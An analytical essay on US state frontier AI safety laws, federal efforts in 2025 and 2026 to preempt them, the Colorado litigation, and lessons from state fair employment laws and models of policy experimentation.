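California passed the first of the frontier laws, Senate Bill 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, a threshold meant to capture only the largest models. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the strictest duties. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and follow it. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

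New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The state has opened registration for these companies, according to *New York RAISE Act* in the trade publication The Paypers (2026). A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which normally supervises banks and insurers, will oversee them, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

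Illinois's Senate Bill 315 takes effect on the same day. From 2028 it will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, which no other state required when the governor signed the bill in July 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

Lack of expertise is a bigger problem for officials enforcing the frontier laws. A civil rights investigator can compare pass rates without understanding the software, but officials have no similar calculation for whether a model could help someone design a weapon. California relies largely on the developer's own account. The attorney general can punish a company for breaking its published framework, but this does little to constrain a company whose framework promises little. Illinois will bring in outside auditors, who may know much more about the models than state officials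 do. That could work better than New York City's bias audits, because the revenue and computing thresholds leave a company less room to decide that the law does not cover it. The auditors will still need access to models that developers guard closely, and there may be few qualified people who have not worked for a company they would audit.

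## Federal attempts to displace state AI laws, 2025 and 2026

In the 1940s and 1950s, opponents of fair employment legislation in Congress only had to block a federal bill, and they left the state laws alone. Since 2025, opponents of state AI laws have used a budget bill, an executive order, an agency policy statement and a lawsuit to try to stop states from enforcing them.

### The moratorium of 2025

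In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill that would have barred states and cities from enforcing laws on AI systems and automated decisions for ten years. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, says the moratorium would have covered every state AI law that was not generally applicable. States could still have enforced their ordinary bans on job discrimination, but New York City could not have enforced its bias audit requirement. The bill contained no federal rules to replace the state ones.

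Supporters chose a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority. Most other bills need 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, the tactic that defeated the fair employment bills of the 1940s. But Senate rules keep provisions that don't affect the budget out of budget bills, so Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money.

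Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against the moratorium, and so did 17 Republican governors. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, on an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. Blackburn wanted to keep a law Tennessee had recently passed to protect singers from AI imitations of their voices. The vote overstates the opposition to preemption, because a compromise between Blackburn and Cruz had just collapsed and the moratorium was already going to fail.

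Republicans returned to the idea within five months. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that they were circulating new wording. It might be added to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In a letter of 26 November, members of Congress told the leaders of both chambers that they strongly opposed putting a moratorium in the bill (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025). Five days earlier, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, a Democrat, had written to the same leaders to defend his state's role (California Attorney General, 2025). Congress passed the defence bill that December without the moratorium.

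### Executive Order 14365

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws. It directed the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging them, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to list the onerous laws and refer them to the task force. Colorado's 2024 act was the only state law Trump criticised by name, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). California had the most to lose, because it had passed more AI rules since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

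A president cannot repeal a state law. Under the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties override state law, but an executive order can do so only if the Constitution or Congress has given the president the power to issue it. In the Continental Air Lines case of 1963, the Supreme Court left open whether a presidential order could ever displace a state law. In 1974 it held that one could, but the order in that case dealt with unions of federal employees, and Congress had let the president regulate the government's own workforce. Congress has not given the president similar power over state AI laws.

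Alan Butler, who directs EPIC, argued four days after the order that the president had no authority to "eliminate" state laws. Butler is right, but Trump did not claim that authority, and his order relied on lawsuits and money instead.

A state law challenged in court stays in force unless a judge blocks it. Trump suggested that the task force argue, among other things, that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. That argument has been harder to win with since 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, even though almost all the pork sold in California came from other states. The Court refused to strike down a state law merely because it affected business elsewhere. Companies would need to show something closer to the "onerous, harassing, and conflicting" rules that Justice Black imagined in 1963.

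The broadband money came from a $42 billion programme that Congress created in 2021 to extend fast internet to places without it. Trump's threat applied to the funds left after a state had paid for building networks. The Supreme Court has allowed Congress to attach conditions to grants, as when it made part of the states' highway money depend on a drinking age of 21. But the conditions must be clear and related to the programme, and Congress had not mentioned AI laws when it created this one. A state that lost money would have had a strong case. A legislature that needed the money might still have weakened its AI law to avoid the dispute, and then no court would have decided whether the threat was lawful.

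### The March framework and the Federal Trade Commission

Trump had also asked his advisers to draft a law for Congress. The White House published its recommendations on 20 March 2026 and asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The recommendations had no legal force. EPIC called them "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems" the same day.

On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, voted to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The statement would treat a law like Colorado's 2024 act as "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. A state law is impliedly preempted when it gets in the way of a federal law, even though Congress did not expressly override it.

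The theory behind the statement dates from the December order, in which Trump asked the FTC to explain when a state forces companies to deceive people. A company's program might rank job applicants by predicted performance, and the company might adjust the ranking because a state bans unequal effects. On the FTC's theory, the company has then changed a truthful output and misled the employer who relies on it. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, similarly complained that Colorado's act would make AI models alter truthful output.

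This theory has three weaknesses. A company that tells the employer about the adjustment deceives nobody. A ranking is also a prediction, and a program trained on biased hiring decisions may predict badly. States have also enforced their own consumer protection laws alongside the federal ban for decades.

EPIC told the FTC on 31 July that the agency had no authority to preempt state law. As a general claim, that is too broad, because an agency's binding regulations can override conflicting state law if Congress has authorized them. But a policy statement is not binding and only announces how the agency reads the law. In 2009 the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Food and Drug Administration's view that its approval of a drug label blocked a patient's suit under state law. A court would probably treat the FTC's statement the same way. The statement was still a proposal at the end of November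 2026.

### The lawsuits against Colorado

xAI sued to block Colorado's 2024 act on 9 April 2026. The Justice Department moved to join the suit on 24 April, and Judge Domenico allowed it the same day. According to the Rocky Mountain Voice, a Colorado news site, the department relied on section 902 of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which lets the attorney general enter equal protection cases that he certifies as important to the public. In 1963 the federal government had supported Colorado's commission against Continental Air Lines. It was now using the Civil Rights Act to oppose a Colorado law against discrimination.

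The Justice Department argued that Colorado's act violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, not that federal law preempted it. The act required AI companies to prevent unintentional unequal effects by race and sex, which the department thought would make them discriminate, and it exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

If Colorado's duty was unconstitutional because it covered unequal effects, Title VII's ban on disparate impact and the Illinois law on hiring software might be too. Justice Scalia raised the question in 2009, but the Supreme Court has never decided it. The department's argument is stronger if a company can meet the duty only by giving some applicants extra points for their race. But a company can also drop a requirement that the job does not need. New York's commission took a similar approach when it had a university redesign the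 sheet metal test for everyone. The objection to the diversity exemption is narrower, since Colorado could have met it by deleting the exemption.

Colorado replaced the act in May, before any court had ruled on these arguments, and dropped the duty the department had mainly targeted. The suit may have sped up the rewrite, but it did not start it. Governor Polis and Attorney General Weiser, both Democrats, had criticised the act well before xAI sued. They had warned that a "state-by-state patchwork" would make it hard to build a strong technology sector, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

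The case is now on hold, and any challenge to the new act would have to concern the notices and explanations companies must give applicants. At the end of November, neither the task force nor the FTC's theory had led to a court ruling on a state AI law.

### The bills in Congress

Congress has clear power to displace state AI laws because AI companies do business across state lines. The bills of 2025 and 2026 differ mainly in how many state laws they would displace.

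| Proposal | State laws that would fall | State laws that would stand |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Almost all laws specific to AI, for ten years | General laws |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Laws on using AI |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, July 2026 | Duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | General laws, and laws on deployers, minors and state purchasing |
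| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Laws weaker than the bill | Laws more protective than the bill |
| SAFE AI Act, outline of November 2026 | None that protects people more strongly | Stronger state laws |

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), it would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models but let them regulate how people use AI. In exchange, it would have imposed federal requirements on frontier developers.

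Under the draft, Illinois could have kept its ban on discriminatory hiring software, because that law governs how employers use AI. Colorado's new act requires employers to explain rejections and developers to describe training data. The requirement for employers would have stood, but the one for developers might not have.

Commentators disagreed about whether the draft would preempt state frontier laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that it could preempt those of California, New York and Illinois. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* said it would not override such laws, including Illinois's. DLA Piper's reading is more convincing, since those laws regulate companies that build models, and Trahan's office later named all three as targets of the next bill.

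Obernolte and Trahan defended the draft in a joint article for Bloomberg Government, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. They called many of the state efforts serious work, but argued that AI's risks cross state lines and that a bipartisan policy would last longer. White House support was uncertain because the White House had been sceptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

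Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". She said states would give up civil rights, consumer and child safety laws and get nothing in return. That overstates what states would lose, since the bar applied to developing models, and understates what they would gain, since the draft did regulate frontier developers. But those regulations would not help a job applicant rejected by a biased program. Public Citizen, a consumer group, also opposed the draft. The Institute for Law & AI thought Congress should not pass it as written, but would have welcomed a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

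### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption clause over seven weeks of consultation, according to a release from Trahan's office on the website Capitol Releases. On 23 July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with two other Republicans and two other Democrats. The act covers only the most advanced models and sets three levels of duties.

- All companies that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents.
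- Companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit.
- Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also let a licensed outside body assess their safety measures continuously.

Section 9(b) would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws it targets. Savings clauses protect state laws that a court might otherwise treat as preempted. Here they cover general laws, rules for deployers and users, laws protecting minors, and states' rules for their own use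 of AI. All five state and city laws on decisions about people would probably stand, since none concerns catastrophic risk.

The word "new" could mean adopted after the federal act, which would spare the three frontier laws because the states have already passed them, or additional to the federal duties, which would displace them. Trahan's office clearly intends the second meaning, but a judge would start with the text of the bill. Even if a court adopted the second meaning, California could probably keep its protection for employees who report dangers, because that is not one of the three areas.

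Replacing the state laws with the FRONTIER Act would change which companies have to publish safety frameworks. A laboratory with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending would fall below California's $500 million revenue threshold but would have to publish a framework under the FRONTIER Act. A company with $600 million in revenue and $500 million in AI spending would have to publish one under California's law but not under the FRONTIER Act, and California could no longer require it.

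Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general who opted in would receive companies' reports and could seek federal penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. They would be enforcing rules that Congress wrote, however, and state legislatures could not add to them.

One of the bill's supporters asked Congress, in a statement on Capitol Releases, not to displace state laws until the federal replacements were ready. The FRONTIER Act gives a new official in the Commerce Department 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks. If the preemption clause took effect first, California could not enforce its law while companies waited for those requirements. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, opposes any bill that preempts state frontier laws without meeting the group's minimum conditions. It argues that even a bill that met them should displace only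 state rules on the task that the federal government takes over.

### From a ceiling to a floor

On 19 November 2026 Trahan published a revision that replaces ceiling preemption with floor preemption. Obernolte had not joined it by early December, although Trahan was still talking to him.

California gives companies 15 days to report a serious incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. If the federal deadline were seven days, the July bill would apply it in both states. Trahan's revision would apply it in California but keep New York's 72-hour deadline.

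Many comparisons would be harder, such as when a state demands faster reports but covers fewer kinds of incident. A court could call that law weaker or stronger depending on whether it compared single clauses or whole statutes. Broadband Breakfast raised the question of who would decide. Section 708 of the 1964 Act avoids most of this difficulty, because a court asks only whether a state law requires or permits what federal law forbids.

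Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released the outline of their SAFE AI Act on the same day. In the announcement, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy said it left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. California, New York and Illinois could therefore keep their frontier AI laws where they were stronger, and states could keep their laws on hiring software.

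The SAFE AI Act would require more of companies than the FRONTIER Act. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a model's release. Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months, so state laws would remain the main binding rules on frontier developers for at least that long.

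Hashim and colleagues also describe a bill by Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, that would make companies get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Like Trahan's revision and the SAFE AI Act, it would leave stronger state laws in place. But Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws.

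### The position in early December 2026

Congress has passed none of these bills. H.R. 9925 is still in committee in its July form, which includes the ceiling, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats then take control of the House, which will be less likely to pass a bill that strips states of power over AI. But a bill with floor preemption would need Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and President Trump could veto it. Maloy is the only Republican sponsor of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare.

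The White House has meanwhile begun to ask more of frontier developers, and its SI Force, which deals with advanced AI, has given them until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. That deadline does not displace the annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028. Colorado's new act and the frontier laws of New York and Illinois all take effect on 1 January, two days before the new Congress meets.

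## What differing state laws can teach

In 1932 the Supreme Court struck down Oklahoma's regulation of ice companies. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, writing that a "single courageous state" could choose to "serve as a laboratory" and test new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". Liberal and conservative justices have quoted him ever since, but Wiseman and Owen (2018) point out in *Federal Laboratories of Democracy* that they have never explained what makes such a laboratory work.

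People can learn from state laws only if the laws differ and stay in force long enough for results to appear, someone measures those results, and lawmakers use what others have found. Comparison is still difficult because states also differ in wealth, industry and politics. Wiseman and Owen liken it to medical research on fifty animals, no two of them alike.

### Why states may try too few new policies

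A governor who tries a new policy takes the blame if it fails, while every other state can copy it if it succeeds. Rose-Ackerman (1980) argued in *Risk Taking and Reelection* that federalism therefore produces less innovation than its admirers expect. Politicians who want to be re-elected are safest waiting until another state has tried a policy and fixed its problems, but if every state waits, the policy is never tried. This argument depends on copying being easy and on politicians gaining little from going first, although some do build careers that way.

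The first fair employment laws fit this argument poorly. New Jersey passed its law a month after New York, and Massachusetts followed the next year, before anyone could know whether New York's law worked. Organised groups wanted these laws and elections were close, so legislators could gain from passing one even if it later failed.

Callander and Harstad (2013), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, asked which policies states try and how many. In their basic model, each of two states picks a version of a policy and decides whether to try it. A trial costs $k$ and succeeds with probability $p$, and a success is worth 1. A state whose trial fails can adopt its neighbour's successful version, but that version suits it less well than its own would have.

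Suppose that $k = 0.3$, $p = 0.5$, and living with the neighbour's preferred version costs a state 0.1. A state on its own would run the trial, because $0.5 - 0.3 = 0.2$. If its neighbour is already running one, the state can wait and copy any success, or run its own trial as well and copy only if its own fails:

$$\text{wait: } 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45 \qquad \text{run a trial: } 0.5 + 0.25 \times 0.9 - 0.3 = 0.425$$

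Waiting is better, so the neighbour has a reason to choose a version that the waiting state would dislike more. In the model's equilibrium, both states move their versions apart until waiting is no longer the better choice. In the table, the assumed loss from a poor fit rises with the square of the distance between a policy and the one the state prefers.

| What the two states try | Value to each state |
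|---|---|
| Versions slightly closer to what the other wants (best for both) | 0.431 |
| The version each prefers | 0.425 |
| Versions further from what the other wants (the equilibrium) | 0.375 |

A state could make its hiring software rules harder to copy by tying audits to an agency or legal category that other states lack. States did not do this with fair employment laws. New York's text was easy to copy, and most states copied it. The model also assumes that each state can see whether the other's trial succeeded and can copy a success perfectly.

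That record looks more like a problem that *Political decentralization and policy experimentation* (Cai and Treisman 2007) identified, in which states acting separately may all try the same promising policy. A national government could try several policies at once in different places. British governments often do, and a 2003 survey counted well over 100 local pilot schemes in five years. But in Cai and Treisman's model, national politicians tend to run too many trials, because they can place the riskiest ones in districts they can lose and still win the election.

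Callander and Harstad also considered a federal government that eventually imposes one version on every state. States then compete to have their own version chosen, which can encourage trials and bring the versions closer together. In a 2015 Stanford Graduate School of Business article, Callander called such guidance "exactly what's needed" to get the most from state laboratories. But in the model, leaving the final choice to the states is always better when $n \geq 1/p$, where $n$ is the number of states and $p$ is each trial's chance of success. If all fifty states ran trials, a single federal rule could help only if each trial had less than a 2 percent chance of success. The case for a federal rule is stronger when uniformity is valuable in itself, as it can be for companies that operate in many states. In the model, though, a payment from each copying state to the state that ran the trial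 can produce the best outcome without any federal rule.

### Pooling what the states learn

In *A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism*, Dorf and Sabel (1998) were more concerned with what happens to the results of state trials than with how many trials states run. They started from the claim that national problems vary too much between places, and change too fast, for Congress to write detailed solutions. Local officials know their own conditions, but on their own they can't tell whether another place has found a better method.

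Dorf and Sabel proposed that Congress set a general goal and pay states and cities to pursue it in their own ways. In return, each would have to declare its aims, propose measures of progress and refine those measures with the others. Federal agencies would group similar places and help them compare results, a practice Dorf and Sabel took from manufacturers. For example, Congress in effect set a drinking age by attaching one to highway money. Under their proposal, it would instead set the goal of safer roads. One state might then raise its drinking age while another improved driver education, and both would publish their results. An official who claimed that a state could not achieve two goals at once would have to explain why a similar state had achieved both.

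Learning from differing state laws depends on states agreeing on what to measure. Dorf and Sabel thought they usually could, because a state that cares most about one purpose rarely rejects the others. A state that wants prisons to punish, for instance, still prefers that released prisoners not reoffend. Agreement would be harder for hiring software. Illinois judges the software by its effects, while Texas looks at the company's intent, so Texas might not accept unequal pass rates as a measure of harm. Both states might agree to count how often software rejects people who could do the job.

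### What lawmakers learned from the fair employment laws

Nineteen years passed between New York's Act and the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which left plenty of time to learn from the state laws. But they offered less variety, because 22 of the 26 states with enforceable laws followed New York's model. Copying can show whether the same law works in different economies, but here it left important choices untested. The states had generally relied on agencies rather than workers' own lawsuits, so Congress had little state experience to draw on when it made private suits central to Title VII.

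Some states did learn from their own experience. Wisconsin, Indiana and Kansas began with agencies that could only persuade, and later gave them the power to issue orders. Indiana did so in 1963. That November, the House Judiciary Committee removed the same power from the federal bill, and the agency Congress created in 1964 never had it. The bill's supporters needed Republican votes, so better evidence from Indiana would probably not have changed the outcome.

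The greatest weakness was measurement. The commissions counted complaints, which could rise because discrimination had worsened, workers trusted the commission more, or a new branch office had opened nearby. New York could have visited a sample of firms each year and counted the Black workers in each kind of job. Pennsylvania had no law until 1955, so the same count there would have allowed a comparison over ten years. The commissions' rules against asking applicants about race made it harder to compare the people employers hired with those they rejected, but did not prevent a count of existing staff.

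South Carolina's yearly figures on its textile mills later let economists date the rise in Black employment there to 1965, but no northern commission left a comparable record. Landes published the first econometric study of the state laws in 1967, after Congress had passed its own law, and Collins's estimates appeared 58 years after New York's law.

Practical knowledge spread much faster. States copied conciliation procedures and lists of banned interview questions, and the National Urban League's method of pressing employers to revise their own hiring practices passed through New York's commission to the EEOC. Carle calls this method "experimentalist", a term associated with Dorf and Sabel. It matches only half of Dorf and Sabel's design, since employers could look for their own remedies but nobody systematically compared the results across firms or states.

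An investigator can see within weeks whether a procedure works, but detecting a small change in wages takes years of data. Crude evidence was also enough to test the worst predictions. By 1950, businessmen in places with fair employment laws could report that the predicted turmoil had not occurred, although they didn't know how many Black workers had benefited.

### What the AI laws can show so far

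California, New York and Illinois have similar frontier AI laws. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the three laws largely share definitions of frontier models and catastrophic risk, and all require safety frameworks and incident reports. They differ mostly in details such as reporting deadlines. Only New York and Illinois require large developers to file information about their ownership, and only Illinois will require annual audits.

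Even these differences will be hard to learn from. A developer usually trains one model and releases it across the country, so the developer must obey all three laws. Whether or not the model causes a disaster, nobody will be able to tell which state's law affected the outcome. Researchers could answer narrower questions, such as whether Illinois's auditors find problems that developers left out of their own reports, or whether reports filed under New York's 72-hour deadline need more correction than those filed under California's 15-day deadline.

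Members of Congress have borrowed from these laws without waiting for such evidence. The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 closely followed their main provisions when California's law had been in force for five months and the other two had not yet taken effect.

Colorado replaced its 2024 act before that act took effect, so legislators were responding to predicted costs rather than results. The new act could provide some evidence from 2027, but its effects may spread beyond the state. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) reports the law firm Mintz's view that software vendors nationwide may adopt Colorado's documentation practices because their Colorado customers will need the documentation. An employer in Texas might then receive the same documents as one in Colorado, and comparing the two states would understate the act's effect. Colorado's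 attorney general must report the number of cases brought under the act, but a low number could mean either that companies complied or that nobody checked whether they had.

In New York City, researchers found audits from only 18 of 391 employers, too few to show how auditing affects hiring. The 2024 student study, the Consumer Reports survey and the Comptroller's audit of December 2025 examined whether employers complied and how the city enforced its law, not who got jobs. They showed that a law has little effect if employers can quietly decide that it does not apply to them. Students gathered much of the evidence by looking at company websites.

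A better comparison began on 1 January 2026, when an Illinois law against AI use with discriminatory effects and a Texas law against AI use intended to discriminate came into force. Eleven months is too short to judge them, and the data needed to compare them may not remain available. Illinois collects figures on the make-up of employers' workforces, but Texas relies on federal reports that the EEOC may stop requiring.

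### How to write a law that others can learn from

A legislature could state in the law what it expects to happen, for example that yearly audits will narrow the gap between groups' pass rates. It would then collect data for at least a year before the audits began. For each type of job, employers would report how many people from each group applied, how many the software passed and how many got the job. They would also name the software and its version, so that researchers could separate the effects of the law from those of a software change.

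States could require different things of employers while counting results in the same way. Suppose that software passes 60 of 100 white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants. A state that counts every applicant would get an impact ratio of 0.75. Another state might count only applicants with the minimum qualifications, say 80 white and 60 Black, including everyone who passed. Both groups would then have a pass rate of 75 percent and the ratio would be 1, so the same software would look biased in the first state and fair in the second.

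No one can assign state laws at random, but a state can randomly choose which of its employers must comply first. In a hypothetical example, 500 large employers must start audits in 2028 and another 500 in 2029. During 2028, the average impact ratio rises from 0.78 to 0.86 in the first group and from 0.78 to 0.82 in the second. The second group does not yet have to run audits, so its gain of 0.04 must have another cause, such as better software. Subtracting that from the first group's gain of 0.08 leaves 0.04 as the effect of the audits.

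The size of the groups matters. If the change in the ratio varies between employers with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of the comparison is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2^2}{500} + \frac{0.2^2}{500}} \approx 0.013$$

The estimated effect is about three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 18 employers in each group, the standard error would be 0.067, too large for researchers to distinguish an effect of 0.04 from chance.

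The two groups may also buy the same software. A developer that fixes its program for employers in the first group may fix it for the second too, which would hide part of the effect. The state could assign starting dates by developer instead of by employer, but the result would be less precise because there are far fewer developers.

The law would also need to fund an independent evaluator and set a fixed date for publishing the findings, before the legislature reviews the law. Colorado's budget for its new act included nothing for evaluation. According to Wiseman and Owen, states tend to leave it out because a law's sponsors already believe that it works, money spent on data can't be spent on running the programme, and much of the benefit goes to other states.

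That is a reason for federal funding. Rose-Ackerman suggested grants for states that search for new methods, and prizes for new ideas. Wiseman and Owen favour a larger federal role in designing trials. Their main example is soil conservation, where the Department of Agriculture sent agents to build research stations, tested methods that varied by region, and measured the results on working farms. But the White House has spent the past year trying to stop states from enforcing AI laws, so it is unlikely to pay for such trials soon. States could first agree on a common form themselves, starting with the three that already collect their own workforce data.

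### Costs and objections

Choosing by lot makes some workers wait longer for protection. Many people would object to this in civil rights law, where they see equal treatment as a right whether or not a study shows that it raises wages. A state can avoid most of this problem by applying the ban on discrimination to every employer at once and staggering only added duties such as audits. Legislatures often stagger duties anyway. Congress phased in Title VII by employer size, which also made some workers wait. That made the effects harder to measure than a lottery would have, because large and small firms differ in many other ways.

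Collecting the data would also create problems. Small employers would have to keep new records, and applicants might not want to state their race. Employers would also fear that rejected applicants could use the figures to sue, and that fear probably discouraged some employers in New York City from publishing audits. Giving the figures only to an evaluator would encourage honest reporting but would withhold evidence from workers with a good case. The evaluator could publish totals, and the enforcement agency could still demand an employer's records when it has grounds to investigate.

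In Callander and Harstad's model, states have more reason to wait when they can easily copy one another's successes, so in some cases two states both do better if each can learn only part of what the other knows. Common reporting could therefore make state trials more useful but less frequent. Grants to the states that go first would offset the incentive to wait.

AI also changes quickly. A study of software that employers used in 2028 might appear in 2031, after they had replaced it. Findings about how people behave should stay useful for longer, such as whether applicants who receive an explanation go on to complain, or whether employers audit their tools when nobody checks.

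Finally, a legislature that wants to learn how well its law works has to leave it unchanged for a while, even if it seems to be working badly. Colorado's legislators would have learned more by letting the 2024 act run for two years, but companies would have had to pay for compliance in the meantime, and the state might have lost jobs. A legislature can limit the harm by deciding in advance what evidence would make it end the trial early, as medical researchers do.

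## Whether the 1964 division of power suits AI

In 1964 Congress set a federal minimum for fair hiring, left stronger state laws in place, and had federal and state agencies share enforcement. One could argue that Congress should do the same for AI.

1. The federal minimum protected workers whom no state had protected.
2. States could ask more of employers without making it impractical to do business in several states.
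3. Federal and state agencies together enforced the law better than either would have alone.
4. AI resembles hiring in the respects that made this possible.
5. So a federal minimum, stronger state laws and shared enforcement would work for AI.

Most of the doubt concerns whether AI resembles hiring closely enough, but the record on jobs is also more mixed than the argument needs.

### How well the arrangement worked for jobs

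The federal minimum clearly helped workers in the South, most visibly in South Carolina's textile mills. Stronger state laws caused few serious conflicts after 1964. Federal courts overrode state limits on women's working hours, but most of the stronger state laws only added protections.

Shared enforcement worked less well at first, because workers often had to wait for a slow state commission and then for an overloaded EEOC. Having two sets of enforcers has mattered most since 2025, when the EEOC stopped pursuing disparate impact cases but states such as Illinois could still bring them.

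The argument also leaves out lawsuits by workers, such as *Griggs*, which they brought after the EEOC failed to reach a settlement with Duke Power. Colorado and Texas allow no private suits under their AI acts, and the FRONTIER Act relies on federal and state attorneys general. A federal minimum that only officials could enforce would copy the 1964 division of power without the private suits that workers used when officials failed them.

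Congress could also share enforcement with the states, as it did in 1964, without letting them add their own rules. Answering questions about the June draft of the Great American AI Act, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) described a single standard with several enforcers, "so the federal government isn't a single point of failure". State attorneys general could sue under that standard. Shared enforcement would help if federal officials neglected to enforce the rules, but not if they wrote weak ones.

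### Hiring rules and AI models

An employer applies a hiring rule to a particular job in a particular place, which is why Justice Black saw little danger in letting Colorado regulate how Continental Air Lines hired pilots. Illinois's law on hiring software likewise governs how an employer in Chicago treats an applicant in Chicago. Illinois's frontier law, by contrast, applies to models that a company in San Francisco trains once and releases everywhere, so any change the company makes to satisfy Illinois also reaches people in Georgia.

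The White House framework of March 2026 calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that states should not regulate, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The phrase fairly describes training a model, though a dangerous model could still harm people in Illinois. It fits an employer's use of hiring software poorly, so the 1964 arrangement suits laws on deployers much better than laws on frontier developers.

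Courts could treat a state rule for AI deployers as a rule for developers. Federal law bars states from setting emission standards for new vehicles. In *Engine Manufacturers Association v. South Coast Air Quality Management District* (2004), the Supreme Court held that this bar could also cover local rules on which vehicles fleet operators may buy, because a manufacturer's right to sell a vehicle means little if nobody may buy it. In 2012 the Court struck down California's ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk. Congress had barred states from adding to federal slaughterhouse rules, and the sales ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated.

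Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expects courts to read a ban on state laws about AI development in the same practical way. He thinks the June draft would almost certainly have displaced the Texas act and Colorado's new one, although both also regulate deployers. This seems right for Colorado's requirement that developers describe their training data, but less convincing for the duties on employers, who can post a notice or explain a rejection without anyone retraining a model.

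Bullock's stronger argument is that a federal agency could enforce AI rules better than states can. Illinois will require audits of frontier developers, but its statute gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them, and the developers will choose and pay their auditors. He expects the auditors to compete to be the least troublesome. California cannot demand much detail in developers' safety frameworks, and he calls the one xAI published under the state's law bare-bones. A federal agency could license auditors and set minimum standards for frameworks. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the Commerce Department's AI centre to run such a system.

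When the EEOC opened in the 1960s, the state commissions had substantial budgets and up to twenty years of experience. Displacing three new frontier AI laws would lose much less than displacing those commissions would have, provided that the federal agency did its job. Bullock admits that it might not, since Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has been sceptical about AI safety.

### What differing rules cost

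Supporters of preemption often object to the patchwork itself. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung 2026), by a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, calls a patchwork of AI rules all but inevitable but does not estimate what it would cost. According to Built In, 38 states adopted more than 100 AI laws in the first half of 2025, but that count does not measure the cost, because each company has to follow only the laws that cover its product.

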